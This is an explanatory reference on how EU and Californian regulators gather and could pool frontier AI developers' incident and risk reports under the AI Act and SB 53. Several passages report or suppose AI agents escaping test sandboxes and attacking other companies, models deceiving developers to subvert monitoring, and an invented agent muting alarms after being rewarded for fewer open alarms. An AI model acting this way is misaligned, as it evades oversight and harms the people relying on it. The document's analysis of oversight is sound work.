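# Government Aggregation of Frontier AI Developers' Risk and Incident Reports under the EU AI Act and California's SB 53

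## The two laws and what an industry-wide risk picture would require

Two public bodies collect risk and incident reports from the companies that build the most capable AI models. The European Commission's AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives reports under the state's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. Under both laws, developers report certain serious incidents and submit some of their own assessments of the risks their models pose. The companies know far more about their models than any official does, so these filings are one of the few ways a government can learn what goes wrong with them. How much it can learn about the industry as a whole depends on whether someone reads the filings together.

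### The models and the dates

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) places frontier models within the wider class of foundation models, which are general models that take large amounts of data and computing power to build and have many uses, from coding to scientific analysis. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so both laws rely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs to its top class, the "general-purpose model with systemic risk". SB 53 sets its threshold for a "frontier model" ten times higher, at 10^26. Training compute is a rough proxy for danger, but a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test.

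SB 53 imposes its heavier duties only on "large frontier developers", which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

The European Commission set up the AI Office in January 2024, and the AI Act entered into force on 1 August of that year. The duties of general-purpose model providers began on 2 August 2025, a year before the Act's general date of application. Radel-Cormann (2025), in *Early application of the AI Act*, attributes the early start to how fast the technology was moving. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes that the AI Office has sole authority to enforce those duties, but its powers to do so began only on 2 August 2026. According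 to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the office can now demand information and documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 101* page. A provider can be fined for breaking the rules or for giving an incomplete or misleading answer to a formal request. The office sent the first such requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

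The reporting duty already applied when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, but the AI Office could not yet fine anyone for ignoring it. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance, according to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The delay to the AI Act that made headlines in 2026 concerns the rules for high-risk AI systems, not the rules described here.

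California moved faster, with Governor Gavin Newsom signing SB 53 on 29 September 2025 and the law taking effect on 1 January 2026. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, lets the state's Attorney General sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million per violation, including failure to report an incident. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center, part of Cal OES, receives filings through an online portal. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page lists two kinds: reports of "critical safety incidents", SB 53's term for four types of event that developers must report, and periodic summaries of companies' assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also give the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed.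 The law therefore requires the state to pool information about incidents, but not the internal-use summaries.

### The case for collecting reports

SB 53's incident reporting draws substantially on the California Report, which Newsom requested in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill. The report was completed in June 2025, and the Legislature endorsed its principles in SB 53's opening findings.

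Bommasani and colleagues argue that even well-designed safety policies will not prevent every harm, so some harms will appear only once people are using a model. A regulator who asks for reports of damage from any source can learn about dangers that nobody had thought to list. The firm that has to write the report may also fix the problem before it grows. Reporting also costs developers little compared with other regulation, since they bear the cost only when something has happened.

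Pooling reports from different developers can also expose hidden weaknesses that several systems share, and standard forms make patterns easier to spot. There is reason to expect shared weaknesses in AI because a jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards, can work on many models from other developers too. An incident at one company can therefore be evidence about its competitors' products, but the competitors may never hear of it unless the company or the government tells them.

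Bommasani and colleagues also list what can go wrong. Reporting criteria that are too narrow miss new dangers, while criteria that are too broad bury serious reports under trivial ones. Reading the reports also costs money. Estimates of what the US federal cybersecurity agency would spend on handling mandatory cyber-incident reports over ten years run into the billions of dollars. And people do not always report even when the law requires it, as experience with adverse reactions to vaccines suggests. All of this evidence comes from other fields. Neither the European nor the Californian scheme was running in June 2025, and it is still largely an open question whether a method that suits vaccines would work for a handful of rival software companies.

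They advised starting with a tight definition of a reportable event, reviewing the reports in aggregate, and widening the definition where the review revealed gaps. California followed the first part. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) points out that SB 53 sets a high bar, for the most part requiring developers to report an event only if it involves death, injury or an actual catastrophe. The push to widen the definition came from news coverage, before the first aggregate report from Cal OES was due. In September 2026, after reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had escaped from tests and attacked other companies, Newsom ordered state agencies to propose adding "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The recommendations he released on 18 November included wider incident reporting, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens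 Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

### One firm's file and the industry's picture

A per-firm file contains one developer's documents. It can show whether the company reported on time, gave a consistent account of an incident and did afterwards what it had promised. Enforcement relies on such files because a fine penalizes one provider for its own conduct. An industry-wide picture is a set of findings about patterns, trends and shared causes across developers. Suppose that three developers each report that an agent got out of a test environment and that they have corrected a configuration error. Each incident looks like a small lapse that has been fixed, but comparing the reports might reveal that all three companies had rented the environment from the same contractor, which has nine other customers.

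In November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, told Portuguese journalists that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents to the AI Office. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said the Commission had seen the reports but still lacked an overall view, and had learned of some cases from the press. It had therefore sent the two companies more questions on 6 November. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, what kinds had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them, and how the companies had changed their practices since.

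These are basic questions, and the office was asking for a count three months after gaining its enforcement powers. Part of the problem was in the individual files, since Virkkunen added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. Pooling the files cannot recover an event that the developer never noticed.

The distinction matters even with so few firms. An official can read eight files more quickly than a larger set, but reading them all doesn't supply the information missing from them. Virkkunen's difficulty arose with only two companies. The small number of firms does make the distinction somewhat less important, and it is a fair argument against building an expensive system.

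The AI Office makes some attempt to look across the field. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on 16 November the Office gave the AI Act's Advisory Forum a stocktaking of technological developments that covered incidents. This is weak evidence that companies' filings feed into such a stocktaking, because the Office could compile one from newspapers.

### Five conditions

To produce an industry-wide risk picture, a reporting system needs coverage, capture, comparability, linkage and synthesis. This test is this reference's own and appears in neither law, though parts of it restate difficulties that the California Report lists. Later sections apply it to both channels. All the examples below are invented.

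*Coverage* means that the relevant firms report. For example, say six companies sell AI agents to hospitals, and all but one must report incidents. The sixth is exempt because it trains its model just below the compute threshold. If it undercuts the others on price and takes half the market over a year, reported incidents would fall by half, and officials tracking them would mistake the drop for an improvement in safety.

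An industry-wide risk picture also requires *capture*, meaning that the relevant events reach the pooled reports. A firm can report faithfully and still leave out most of what matters. For example, an AI agent might wipe a payroll company's records. If the staff restore them from a backup overnight and nobody is harmed, the developer's lawyers may correctly conclude that the event doesn't meet the legal definition of a reportable incident. The same fault could then affect eleven more customers and not appear in the pooled reports until it reaches a customer with no backup.

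*Comparability* requires that entries mean the same thing across developers. Suppose two developers each find that forty of their agents tried the same exploit over a weekend. If one files a single report and the other files forty, anyone who counts entries will conclude that the second has the worse problem, even though the two differ only in what they count as one incident.

*Linkage* lets officials join related entries. For example, a developer might report in March that its agent copied passwords from "a cloud vendor". In April, another developer might report that an unknown party used stolen passwords to run its model at "a third-party host". The host is that same vendor, and the passwords are the same ones, but neither report names the vendor and the two share no reference number. The database therefore records one chain of events as two unrelated incidents.

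*Synthesis* means that someone analyses the pooled reports and passes the result to people who can act on it. Suppose the earlier steps have gone well and the system holds fourteen complete, comparable reports, eleven of which trace back to the same piece of open-source software. Each report belongs to a case officer who handles one company and closes the case once that company has answered. Synthesis fails if nobody is responsible for the search that would reveal the shared source. It also fails if an analyst runs that search but the resulting memo is never shared outside the agency, and developers keep installing the software.

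Of these failures, missing firms and missing events are much harder to detect than mismatched or unanalysed entries, because an official cannot see them in the pooled reports. A small number of reports can therefore look like a small number of incidents. If the firms required to report account for 80% of the relevant events and report half of those, the pool contains 40% of the events. As long as that share stays constant, a rising count still means that incidents are rising. But a first fine, a new legal definition or a month of bad headlines could change the share, doubling the number of reports with no change in what the models do.

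The conditions are also in tension. Starting with a narrow definition, as Bommasani and colleagues advised, makes reports easier to compare but misses some incidents. The wider definition now under consideration in California would have roughly the opposite effect, and it would give Cal OES a good deal more to read.

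## What developers send to the EU AI Office

The developer of a model in the AI Act's top class may send the AI Office five kinds of material over the model's life. The Act requires some of this material from every developer in the class. The Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, requires the rest from signatories only.

| Material | When it reaches the AI Office | Source of the duty | What officials could count across developers |
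|---|---|---|---|
| Notification of a model | Unasked, within two weeks | Article 52 | Models, developers, training compute |
| Technical documentation | On request | Article 53 and Annex XI | Compute, energy use, number of parameters |
| Safety framework | Unasked, within five business days of the developer confirming it | The Code | Very little, since each company sets its own risk tiers |
| Model Report | Unasked, by the time of release, with later updates | The Code | Which risks the developer judged acceptable |
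| Serious-incident reports | Unasked, "without undue delay" | Article 55, with deadlines in days from the Code | Dates, models, types of harm |

The EU amended the Act in July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the amendments from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, contains no changes to the three articles in the table.

### Notification and technical documentation

Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the condition for systemic risk, or of the developer learning that it will. This wording appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. A company planning a training run of 4 × 10^25 operations knows before it starts that the model will pass the 10^25 threshold, so the Commission can receive the notification months before the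 model has customers.

The notification must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, which for most models will be an estimate of training compute. The developer can add arguments that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds them unconvincing, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has notified. These notifications are the closest thing the AI Office has to a full count of such models, and they contribute to a list that the Commission must publish. The range of models they cover may change soon. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the 10^25 threshold as under review, and a higher threshold would reduce the number of notifications even if the industry stayed the same.

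Article 53 requires developers to write technical documentation and keep it current, but the AI Office and national authorities receive it only if they request it. Annex XI sets the minimum contents, which include the model's architecture and number of parameters, its release date, its training process and data, the compute and energy used in training, and, for models with systemic risk, the results of evaluations and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). A developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, who keeps a copy available for ten years after the model's release.

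The compute and energy figures in this documentation are the best suited to comparison, because Article 53 lets the Commission specify how developers measure and calculate them, with the stated aim of "comparable and verifiable documentation". It gives the Commission no such power over evaluation results, which would be more useful for studying risk. Developers submit the documents only on request, so the AI Office could build an industry-wide table only by sending every company the same request.

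### The safety framework and the Model Report

Article 55 also obliges developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, and protect the models against theft and intrusion, but it does not oblige them to send anyone the results. Of its four duties, only the one on serious incidents includes reporting.

The Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* turns Article 55's general duties into specific commitments. Developers may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until the EU has a harmonised technical standard. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that has not signed must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. A signatory that stops sending its reports loses its simplest evidence that it is complying with Article 55.

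The safety framework describes how a company manages risk across its models. It defines tiers of risk, usually by what a model can do, and states which safeguards the company will apply at each tier and when it expects its models to reach the next one. Signatories send the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework, and of any update, within five business days of confirming it.

The Model Report applies that framework to one model. It has to cover:

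- what the model is, what it can do and how the developer intends it to behave;
- why the developer considers the remaining risks acceptable, and what would overturn that judgment;
- how the developer identified, tested and reduced the risks, with results and random samples of the model's inputs and outputs during evaluations;
- any reports by independent outside evaluators.

Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; offensive cyber capability; and harmful manipulation. Because all signatories assess the same four, officials could build a table with a row for each model and a column for each risk, and enter the developer's conclusion in each cell. Evaluation scores would be much harder to include because companies can choose different tests.

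Developers must submit a Model Report before the model goes on the market, according to *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI. The Code lets a developer acting in good faith send an interim version and take up to 15 more business days to complete the full report. The developer must revise the report when it has reason to think that its justification for release no longer holds, for example because users have found a way around an important safeguard. It must also send an updated report at least every six months for each of its most capable models on the market, unless the model has not changed or a more capable replacement is less than a month away.

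The six-monthly update may be the most useful of these documents for following the industry over time. Companies send it whether or not anything has gone wrong, whereas they file an incident report only after someone has been hurt or has lost something. But each update covers one company's models, and companies release models on different dates, so an official comparing two updates in June might have one from May and another from January.

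The Act also provides for reports that would be easier to aggregate. Article 56 directs the AI Office to aim for regular reports from signatories on how they are carrying out their commitments, measured "as appropriate" against key performance indicators. It doesn't specify the indicators, but if all signatories reported, for example, the median time between discovering a jailbreak and blocking it, the AI Office could track that figure across the industry. The article also requires the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, to monitor whether the Code is achieving its objectives. This involves looking at signatories together, but the Commission could do it without analysing any incidents.

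### What counts as a serious incident

Article 55(1)(c) requires developers to track and document serious incidents, and to report the relevant information along with possible corrective measures. They report to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. Article 3(49) defines which incidents count as serious, combining an opening condition with a list of harms.

The opening condition is "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to" a listed harm. The wording covers incidents as well as malfunctions, so it includes cases where a model works as designed but helps a criminal injure someone. "Indirectly" covers cases where a person acts between the system's output and the harm, as when a nurse follows a chatbot's wrong advice about a dose. "Leads to" requires that the harm has happened, so a near miss does not qualify.

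The word "system" causes some difficulty because an AI system is a product that people use, while Article 55 puts the duty on the developer of the model inside it. That developer may have sold access to another company and never seen the product, so it has to learn about the harm from its customer, users or the press. The Code therefore commits signatories to look at outside sources, such as media reports and incident databases, and to make it easy for others to report incidents to them.

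The list of harms has four points.

(a) *The death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health*, is the clearest of the four categories, though proving the model's part in the harm may be difficult. The Code expressly includes harm to mental health.

(b) *A serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure.* The disruption must meet both conditions. If an agent shut down a city's water pumps for nine hours before engineers restarted them, residents would call the disruption serious, but the developer's lawyers could argue that it was not irreversible because the pumps were running again.

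(c) *The infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights.* This point sets no minimum level of seriousness. As worded, it would cover an agent's unlawful rejection of one job applicant because of her ethnicity. A developer often cannot tell whether such an incident has occurred without first deciding a legal question that a court might take years to settle.

(d) *Serious harm to property or the environment.* The Act gives no figure for property damage and no measure of environmental harm.

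Two developers could apply these four points honestly to the same facts and reach different conclusions. The European Commission (2025) has begun to explain the definition, but for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as tools for screening job applicants. In September 2025 it consulted on draft guidance about the incidents these providers must report to national authorities. The draft quotes the definition in Article 3(49) but expressly leaves aside the duty in Article 55. Model developers can look to it for hints, but the AI Office may read the definition differently. The law firm Latham & Watkins found that the Code leaves open the criteria for reporting a serious incident, which gives developers some leeway.

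### Deadlines and follow-up reports

The Act's only deadline for these reports is "without undue delay". The Code replaces it with a number of days, which depends on the harm:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or a model copying its own weights out of the company;
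- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, an infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

The reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident. ALLAI explains that a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough.

The two-day and five-day limits come from the Code, although the law firm BCLP attributes them to the AI Act itself. Article 73 of the Act does set limits of 2, 10 and 15 days, but for high-risk systems. The Code applies those limits to models and adds the five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches. Missing one of the Code's deadlines breaks a voluntary commitment, but the AI Office would still have to show that the delay was "undue" to establish a breach of Article 55. A signatory that reported a death after three weeks would have trouble arguing that the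 delay was not undue.

The five-day category includes cybersecurity breaches, which are not among the four harms in Article 3(49). If thieves copy a model's weights but nobody has yet used them to hurt anyone, the Code sets a deadline for reporting the theft, even though the Act's definition does not clearly include it. A signatory that follows the Code will report the theft, while a developer that relies on the Act alone could argue that it has nothing to report. Comparing their reports would then make the signatory look less secure.

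After the initial report, the Code requires an intermediate report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolution. Signatories must also keep incident records for at least five years, as Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes, and other safety records for ten.

If several similar incidents occur before a report is due, the developer may include them all in the report on the earliest one. This reduces paperwork, but there may be fewer reports than incidents.

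### The template of November 2025

On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents involving models with systemic risk. MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025) describes the Commission's aim as consistent and transparent reporting. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025), the template's fields follow the information required under the Code's Commitment 9, and developers can use it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55. Of the nine items Commitment 9 lists, developers must include seven in the initial report, as far as they know them, and can supply the other two later.

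| Information under Commitment 9 | Due | Could officials count it across developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | Initial report | Yes |
| The harm, and the people it affected | Initial report | Yes, after sorting the harms into types |
| The chain of events | Initial report | No, it is a narrative |
| The model involved | Initial report | Yes |
| Material showing the model's involvement | Initial report | No |
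| The developer's response, taken or planned | Initial report | Partly, after sorting |
| What the developer recommends that authorities do | Initial report | Partly, after sorting |
| Root cause, including inputs, outputs and failed safeguards | Later report | Only with a shared list of causes |
| Related patterns, such as data on near misses | Later report | Only with a shared definition of a near miss |

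The items that are easiest to count are also the least informative. An official could use the dates, models and harms to work out how many incidents happened in a quarter, how long they lasted and whether one model appears unusually often. To find out that five companies' incidents had the same cause, the official would need the narrative and the root-cause analysis, which each developer writes in its own words. The Commission could make this easier by offering a fixed list of causes next to the free text, but this would lose some accuracy in cases that fit none of the options.

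Commitment 9 has no separate item for other developers' models or shared suppliers, so officials can link two reports through a common cloud host only if both developers happened to name it.

The incident reports cover near misses only in the last row of the table, and only those connected to a serious incident.

Some companies may hesitate to report any of this to a regulator that can fine them. The Commission says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. But the AI Office can still investigate the conduct that a report describes, so reporting does not give a company immunity.

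### Confidentiality and the national authorities

Article 78, the Act's confidentiality rule, covers the information that developers hand over under Articles 53 and 55, including trade secrets. It requires the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, as well as inspections and investigations, legal proceedings, and public and national security. Authorities may request only the data strictly necessary for their task. They must keep it secure and delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose.

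The AI Office can still compare different companies' files. Article 78 restricts what officials share with outsiders, and an analyst inside the office can compare eight Model Reports without disclosing anything. The deletion rule makes it harder to compare reports over time. Comparing the incidents of 2027 with those of 2031 requires the old reports, and an analyst who wanted them kept would have to argue that the AI Office collected them partly to study trends. That argument seems reasonable for incident reports, which are useful largely because they can be compared, and weaker for documents that the office requested to settle one question about one company.

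Article 78's confidentiality duties do not affect the exchange of information between the Commission and national authorities, or the spreading of warnings. The AI Office can therefore pass a developer's incident report to the Irish or Dutch authority, for example, which must also keep it confidential. For most model reports, the Act allows the office to forward them but does not require it. The developer decides whether it is "appropriate" to send its report to a national authority as well. If it doesn't, the authority depends on the AI Office to forward the report.

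The AI Office must pass information to national authorities in two situations. Under Article 75, a national authority that cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model can make a reasoned request to the AI Office, which then has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. The second situation arises from the 2026 amendments, which put the AI Office in charge of most systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. Providers of the high-risk ones must report serious incidents directly to the office, and the office must promptly send the relevant information to the authority of the member state where the provider or its representative is based. A recruitment tool that a model developer builds and sells itself would be an example. The rules that classify such tools as high-risk apply only from December 2027, so the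 office should have few or no such reports to pass on before then.

Article 78 also lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU where necessary, if the two sides have an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. That would be the obvious legal route for the Commission to share an incident report with California.

### An invented incident, from discovery to final report

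Suppose a developer called Tessel has signed the Code, and a software company sells an agent built on Tessel's model. A cold store in Rotterdam uses the agent to manage its refrigeration. On Saturday 6 March 2027, the agent mutes a group of alarms it classified as duplicates. A compressor fails that night, no alarm sounds, and by Monday €7 million worth of meat and vaccines has spoiled.

On 15 March the software company sends Tessel the agent's logs and writes that the model seems to have muted the alarms. Tessel's engineers reproduce the fault on 18 March. The lawyers must now classify the incident. Food distribution may count as critical infrastructure, but the cold store was running again within days, so they conclude that the disruption was not irreversible and that the two-day deadline does not apply. They decide that the incident counts as serious harm to property, which has a 15-day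 deadline. The report is due on 2 April if the 15 days run from the engineers' confirmation of the fault, or on 30 March if the software company's note was enough for a reasonable suspicion. Tessel files on 30 March.

In its initial report, Tessel gives the dates, the loss, the model and what it knows of the chain of events. It attaches log extracts and states that it has told its customers to stop the agent from muting alarms. Under root cause, it writes that it is still investigating. The Dutch authorities receive a copy only if Tessel considers that appropriate or the AI Office forwards one.

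The fault is still there four weeks later, so Tessel sends an intermediate report on 27 April. By then it has searched other customers' logs and found twelve more sites where the agent had muted a genuine alarm. Staff at all twelve had noticed in time. On 11 May Tessel releases a corrected model and treats the incident as resolved, so its final report is due by 10 July. Tessel sends it on 8 July, four months after the food spoiled, and traces the fault to a training stage that rewarded the model for reducing the number of open alarms.

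Tessel's report gives the AI Office a date, a model, a sum of money, a cause and twelve near misses. If the compressor in Rotterdam had kept running, Tessel would have had no serious incident to report, and the agent would have continued muting alarms at thirteen sites.

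## What developers send to California's Office of Emergency Services

Under SB 53, developers write four kinds of document about their models. They send two to Cal OES in confidence and publish the other two on their own websites.

| Document | Who must write it | When | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident report | Every frontier developer | Within 15 days of discovering the incident | Cal OES, and officials with whom the state shares it |
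| Internal-use summary | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Cal OES staff who need to know |
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Reviewed yearly, with material changes published within 30 days | Anyone |
| Transparency report | Every frontier developer, with risk assessments from large ones only | By the time of a model's release | Anyone |

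The two published documents resemble the safety framework and Model Report that signatories of the EU's Code send to the AI Office. The AI Office receives the framework unredacted, but Cal OES can read only the public versions of the California documents. According to the statute as reproduced by AGORA, developers may redact the California documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must keep the full text for five years, but SB 53 does not require them to show it to Cal OES.

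### Catastrophic risk

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes:

- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people;
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property.

The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

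- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 does not define "incident", so the phrase "single incident" can be read in more than one way. If an unsupervised agent stole $40 million from each of thirty banks over a month, the total would be $1.2 billion, but it would pass the threshold only if the thirty thefts counted as one incident.

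The human oversight condition excludes much more. If a criminal gang used a model to attack a power grid and a gang member approved each step, the attack would not meet the condition as worded, however much damage it did. The EU's Code does not have this gap, because signatories must assess offensive cyber capability whether or not a person directs the attack. They must also assess harmful manipulation, which is not on California's list.

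SB 53 also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Property can be intangible, so destroyed data may count towards the $1 billion, but a fall in a company's share price does not.

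### The four kinds of critical safety incident

A developer must report an incident if it falls into one of four categories:

- *Weight theft or tampering*: unauthorized access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury.
- *Catastrophic harm*: harm resulting from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- *Loss of control*: loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
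- *Deception of the developer*: a model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.

Every category of incident except deception requires that harm has already happened. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators narrowed certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm" in response to opponents' concerns. Developers therefore don't have to report a theft of weights to California if it has hurt nobody, although the EU's Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting one. SB 53's whistleblower provisions use a slightly wider definition of a critical safety incident, which includes a theft that causes only property damage, but that definition doesn't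 affect what developers must report to Cal OES.

The categories require very different amounts of harm. A developer must report a loss of control that causes any injury, so it would have to report an agent that escaped its operator's control and broke a warehouse worker's wrist with a robot arm. If the agent instead destroyed $900 million worth of data without injuring anyone, the developer would not have to report it unless the agent had also deceived the developer in the way the law describes. The law does not define "loss of control", and a developer could argue that an agent that misunderstood its instructions was never out of control.

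The catastrophic-harm category can also be read in two ways. The natural reading requires that more than 50 people were killed or seriously injured, or that more than $1 billion in property was lost. But a catastrophic risk could arguably materialize without causing that much harm. For example, an escaped agent might attack a hospital network in a way that could easily have killed hundreds of people, but cause only $3 million in damage before engineers stop it. Under the natural reading, the developer would not have to report this as catastrophic harm.

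Deception is the only category that could warn Cal OES before anyone is hurt, but its conditions are strict. The model must deceive its developer, so an agent that lies to a customer does not qualify. The developer must also judge whether the behaviour shows a material increase in catastrophic risk, and two companies could easily judge the same transcript differently.

SB 53 excludes safety evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion more broadly, as covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running when its agents attacked Hugging Face, but by OpenAI's account that test measured how good the models were at hacking. Jonathan Snow, deputy director of Cal OES's Homeland Security Division, nevertheless told an Assembly hearing on 10 August 2026 that the attack "did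 not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. OpenAI has since called for amendments that would require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

Tessel, the invented developer whose model muted the alarms at a cold store in Rotterdam, had to report the spoilage of €7 million worth of food and vaccines to the AI Office. If the same thing had happened in Oakland, Tessel would not have had to report it to Cal OES.

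### The two deadlines

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. SB 53 does not specify what counts as discovery. If engineers notice strange gaps in a model's logs on 1 June and conclude on 20 June that the model had been hiding its actions, the report could be due on 16 June or 5 July, depending on which date counts as discovery. Under the EU's Code, a reasonable suspicion is enough to start the reporting period.

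A developer that discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury has only 24 hours to disclose it to an appropriate authority, which may be a law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) describes this as a shorter deadline for notifying Cal OES, but the statute does not require the developer to send the disclosure there. In the first day, an agency that can stop the harm, such as an AI agent tampering with a hospital's insulin pumps, is more useful than an office that compiles reports.

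It is less clear whether the developer must also report to Cal OES afterwards. The codified section, available on Counsel Stack, makes the 15-day duty "subject to" the 24-hour rule. This could mean that both duties apply, or that the urgent disclosure replaces the ordinary report. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the 15-day deadline as applying "unless the incident presents an imminent threat", which suggests that the disclosure replaces the report. The case for requiring both seems stronger, because a developer can comply with both duties. A cautious company would file both. If the disclosure does replace the report, Cal OES could miss some of the most dangerous incidents, because SB 53 does not require the police or any other recipient to pass the disclosure on.

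Developers do not have to follow up either report. A company that learns more after filing with Cal OES, such as the cause of an incident, "may" submit an amended report. Under the EU's Code, by contrast, Tessel had to keep sending reports until it had explained why its model muted the alarms.

### The portal and its four fields

Developers file both kinds of confidential document through the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's portal. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page directs anyone submitting an incident report or a summary to the center. Members of the public can also report incidents, but Cal OES is required to review only developers' reports.

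SB 53 sets out four items that the mechanism for reporting incidents must include:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- "a short and plain statement" describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

A report could include all four and still give officials very little information. Suppose a developer submits this: "On 3 May, during internal use, a frontier model used deceptive techniques to subvert our monitoring. This demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. We have restricted the model's access." An official would know the date, the category and that the incident happened inside the company, but not which model was involved, what it was trying to do, how long the deception went undetected or why the monitoring failed.

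The list has no separate item for the model, the severity of the harm, the cause, the developer's response or any other company involved. Reports will often include some of this anyway, because a developer reporting a loss of control has to mention a death or an injury to explain why the incident qualifies, and most companies would probably name the model in their description. But an official checking whether one model appeared in several reports would have to search the descriptions, and would miss any report that didn't name it.

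Cal OES could improve the form without a new law, because the statute requires the reporting mechanism to include the four items but does not prohibit others. The office could add a menu of causes, for example, or a field for the name of a cloud provider. Its power to penalize a developer for leaving an added field blank is more doubtful. The Cal OES page that links to the portal does not list the questions on the form.

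### Summaries of risks from internal use

AI companies use their models internally before releasing them, for example to write code, run experiments or test security. So some of the most capable models are in use before customers or outside researchers know much about them. KQED reports that the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran partly on an unreleased model that OpenAI described as more capable than its released model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

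Large frontier developers must send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of their frontier models. This wording does not itself require an assessment. That obligation comes indirectly from the frontier AI framework, in which a company must describe how it assesses and manages these risks, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must then comply with its framework. How often and how thoroughly it assesses its models depends largely on what it wrote in that framework.

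Developers send the summaries every three months by default, but a developer can set another reasonable schedule by notifying Cal OES in writing. SB 53 does not require Cal OES to approve the schedule. Eight companies on the default schedule would send 32 summaries a year. If four of them switched to yearly summaries, the total would fall to 20, and a dangerous change in how one of those four used its models could go unreported for most of a year.

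This flexibility is reasonable in some cases. A company that assesses its models whenever it trains a new one may have nothing to add in a quarter when it trains none, and a summary written only to meet a deadline wastes the company's time and the officials'. But the default quarterly schedule gives officials regular reports even when nothing has gone wrong, which incident reports cannot do.

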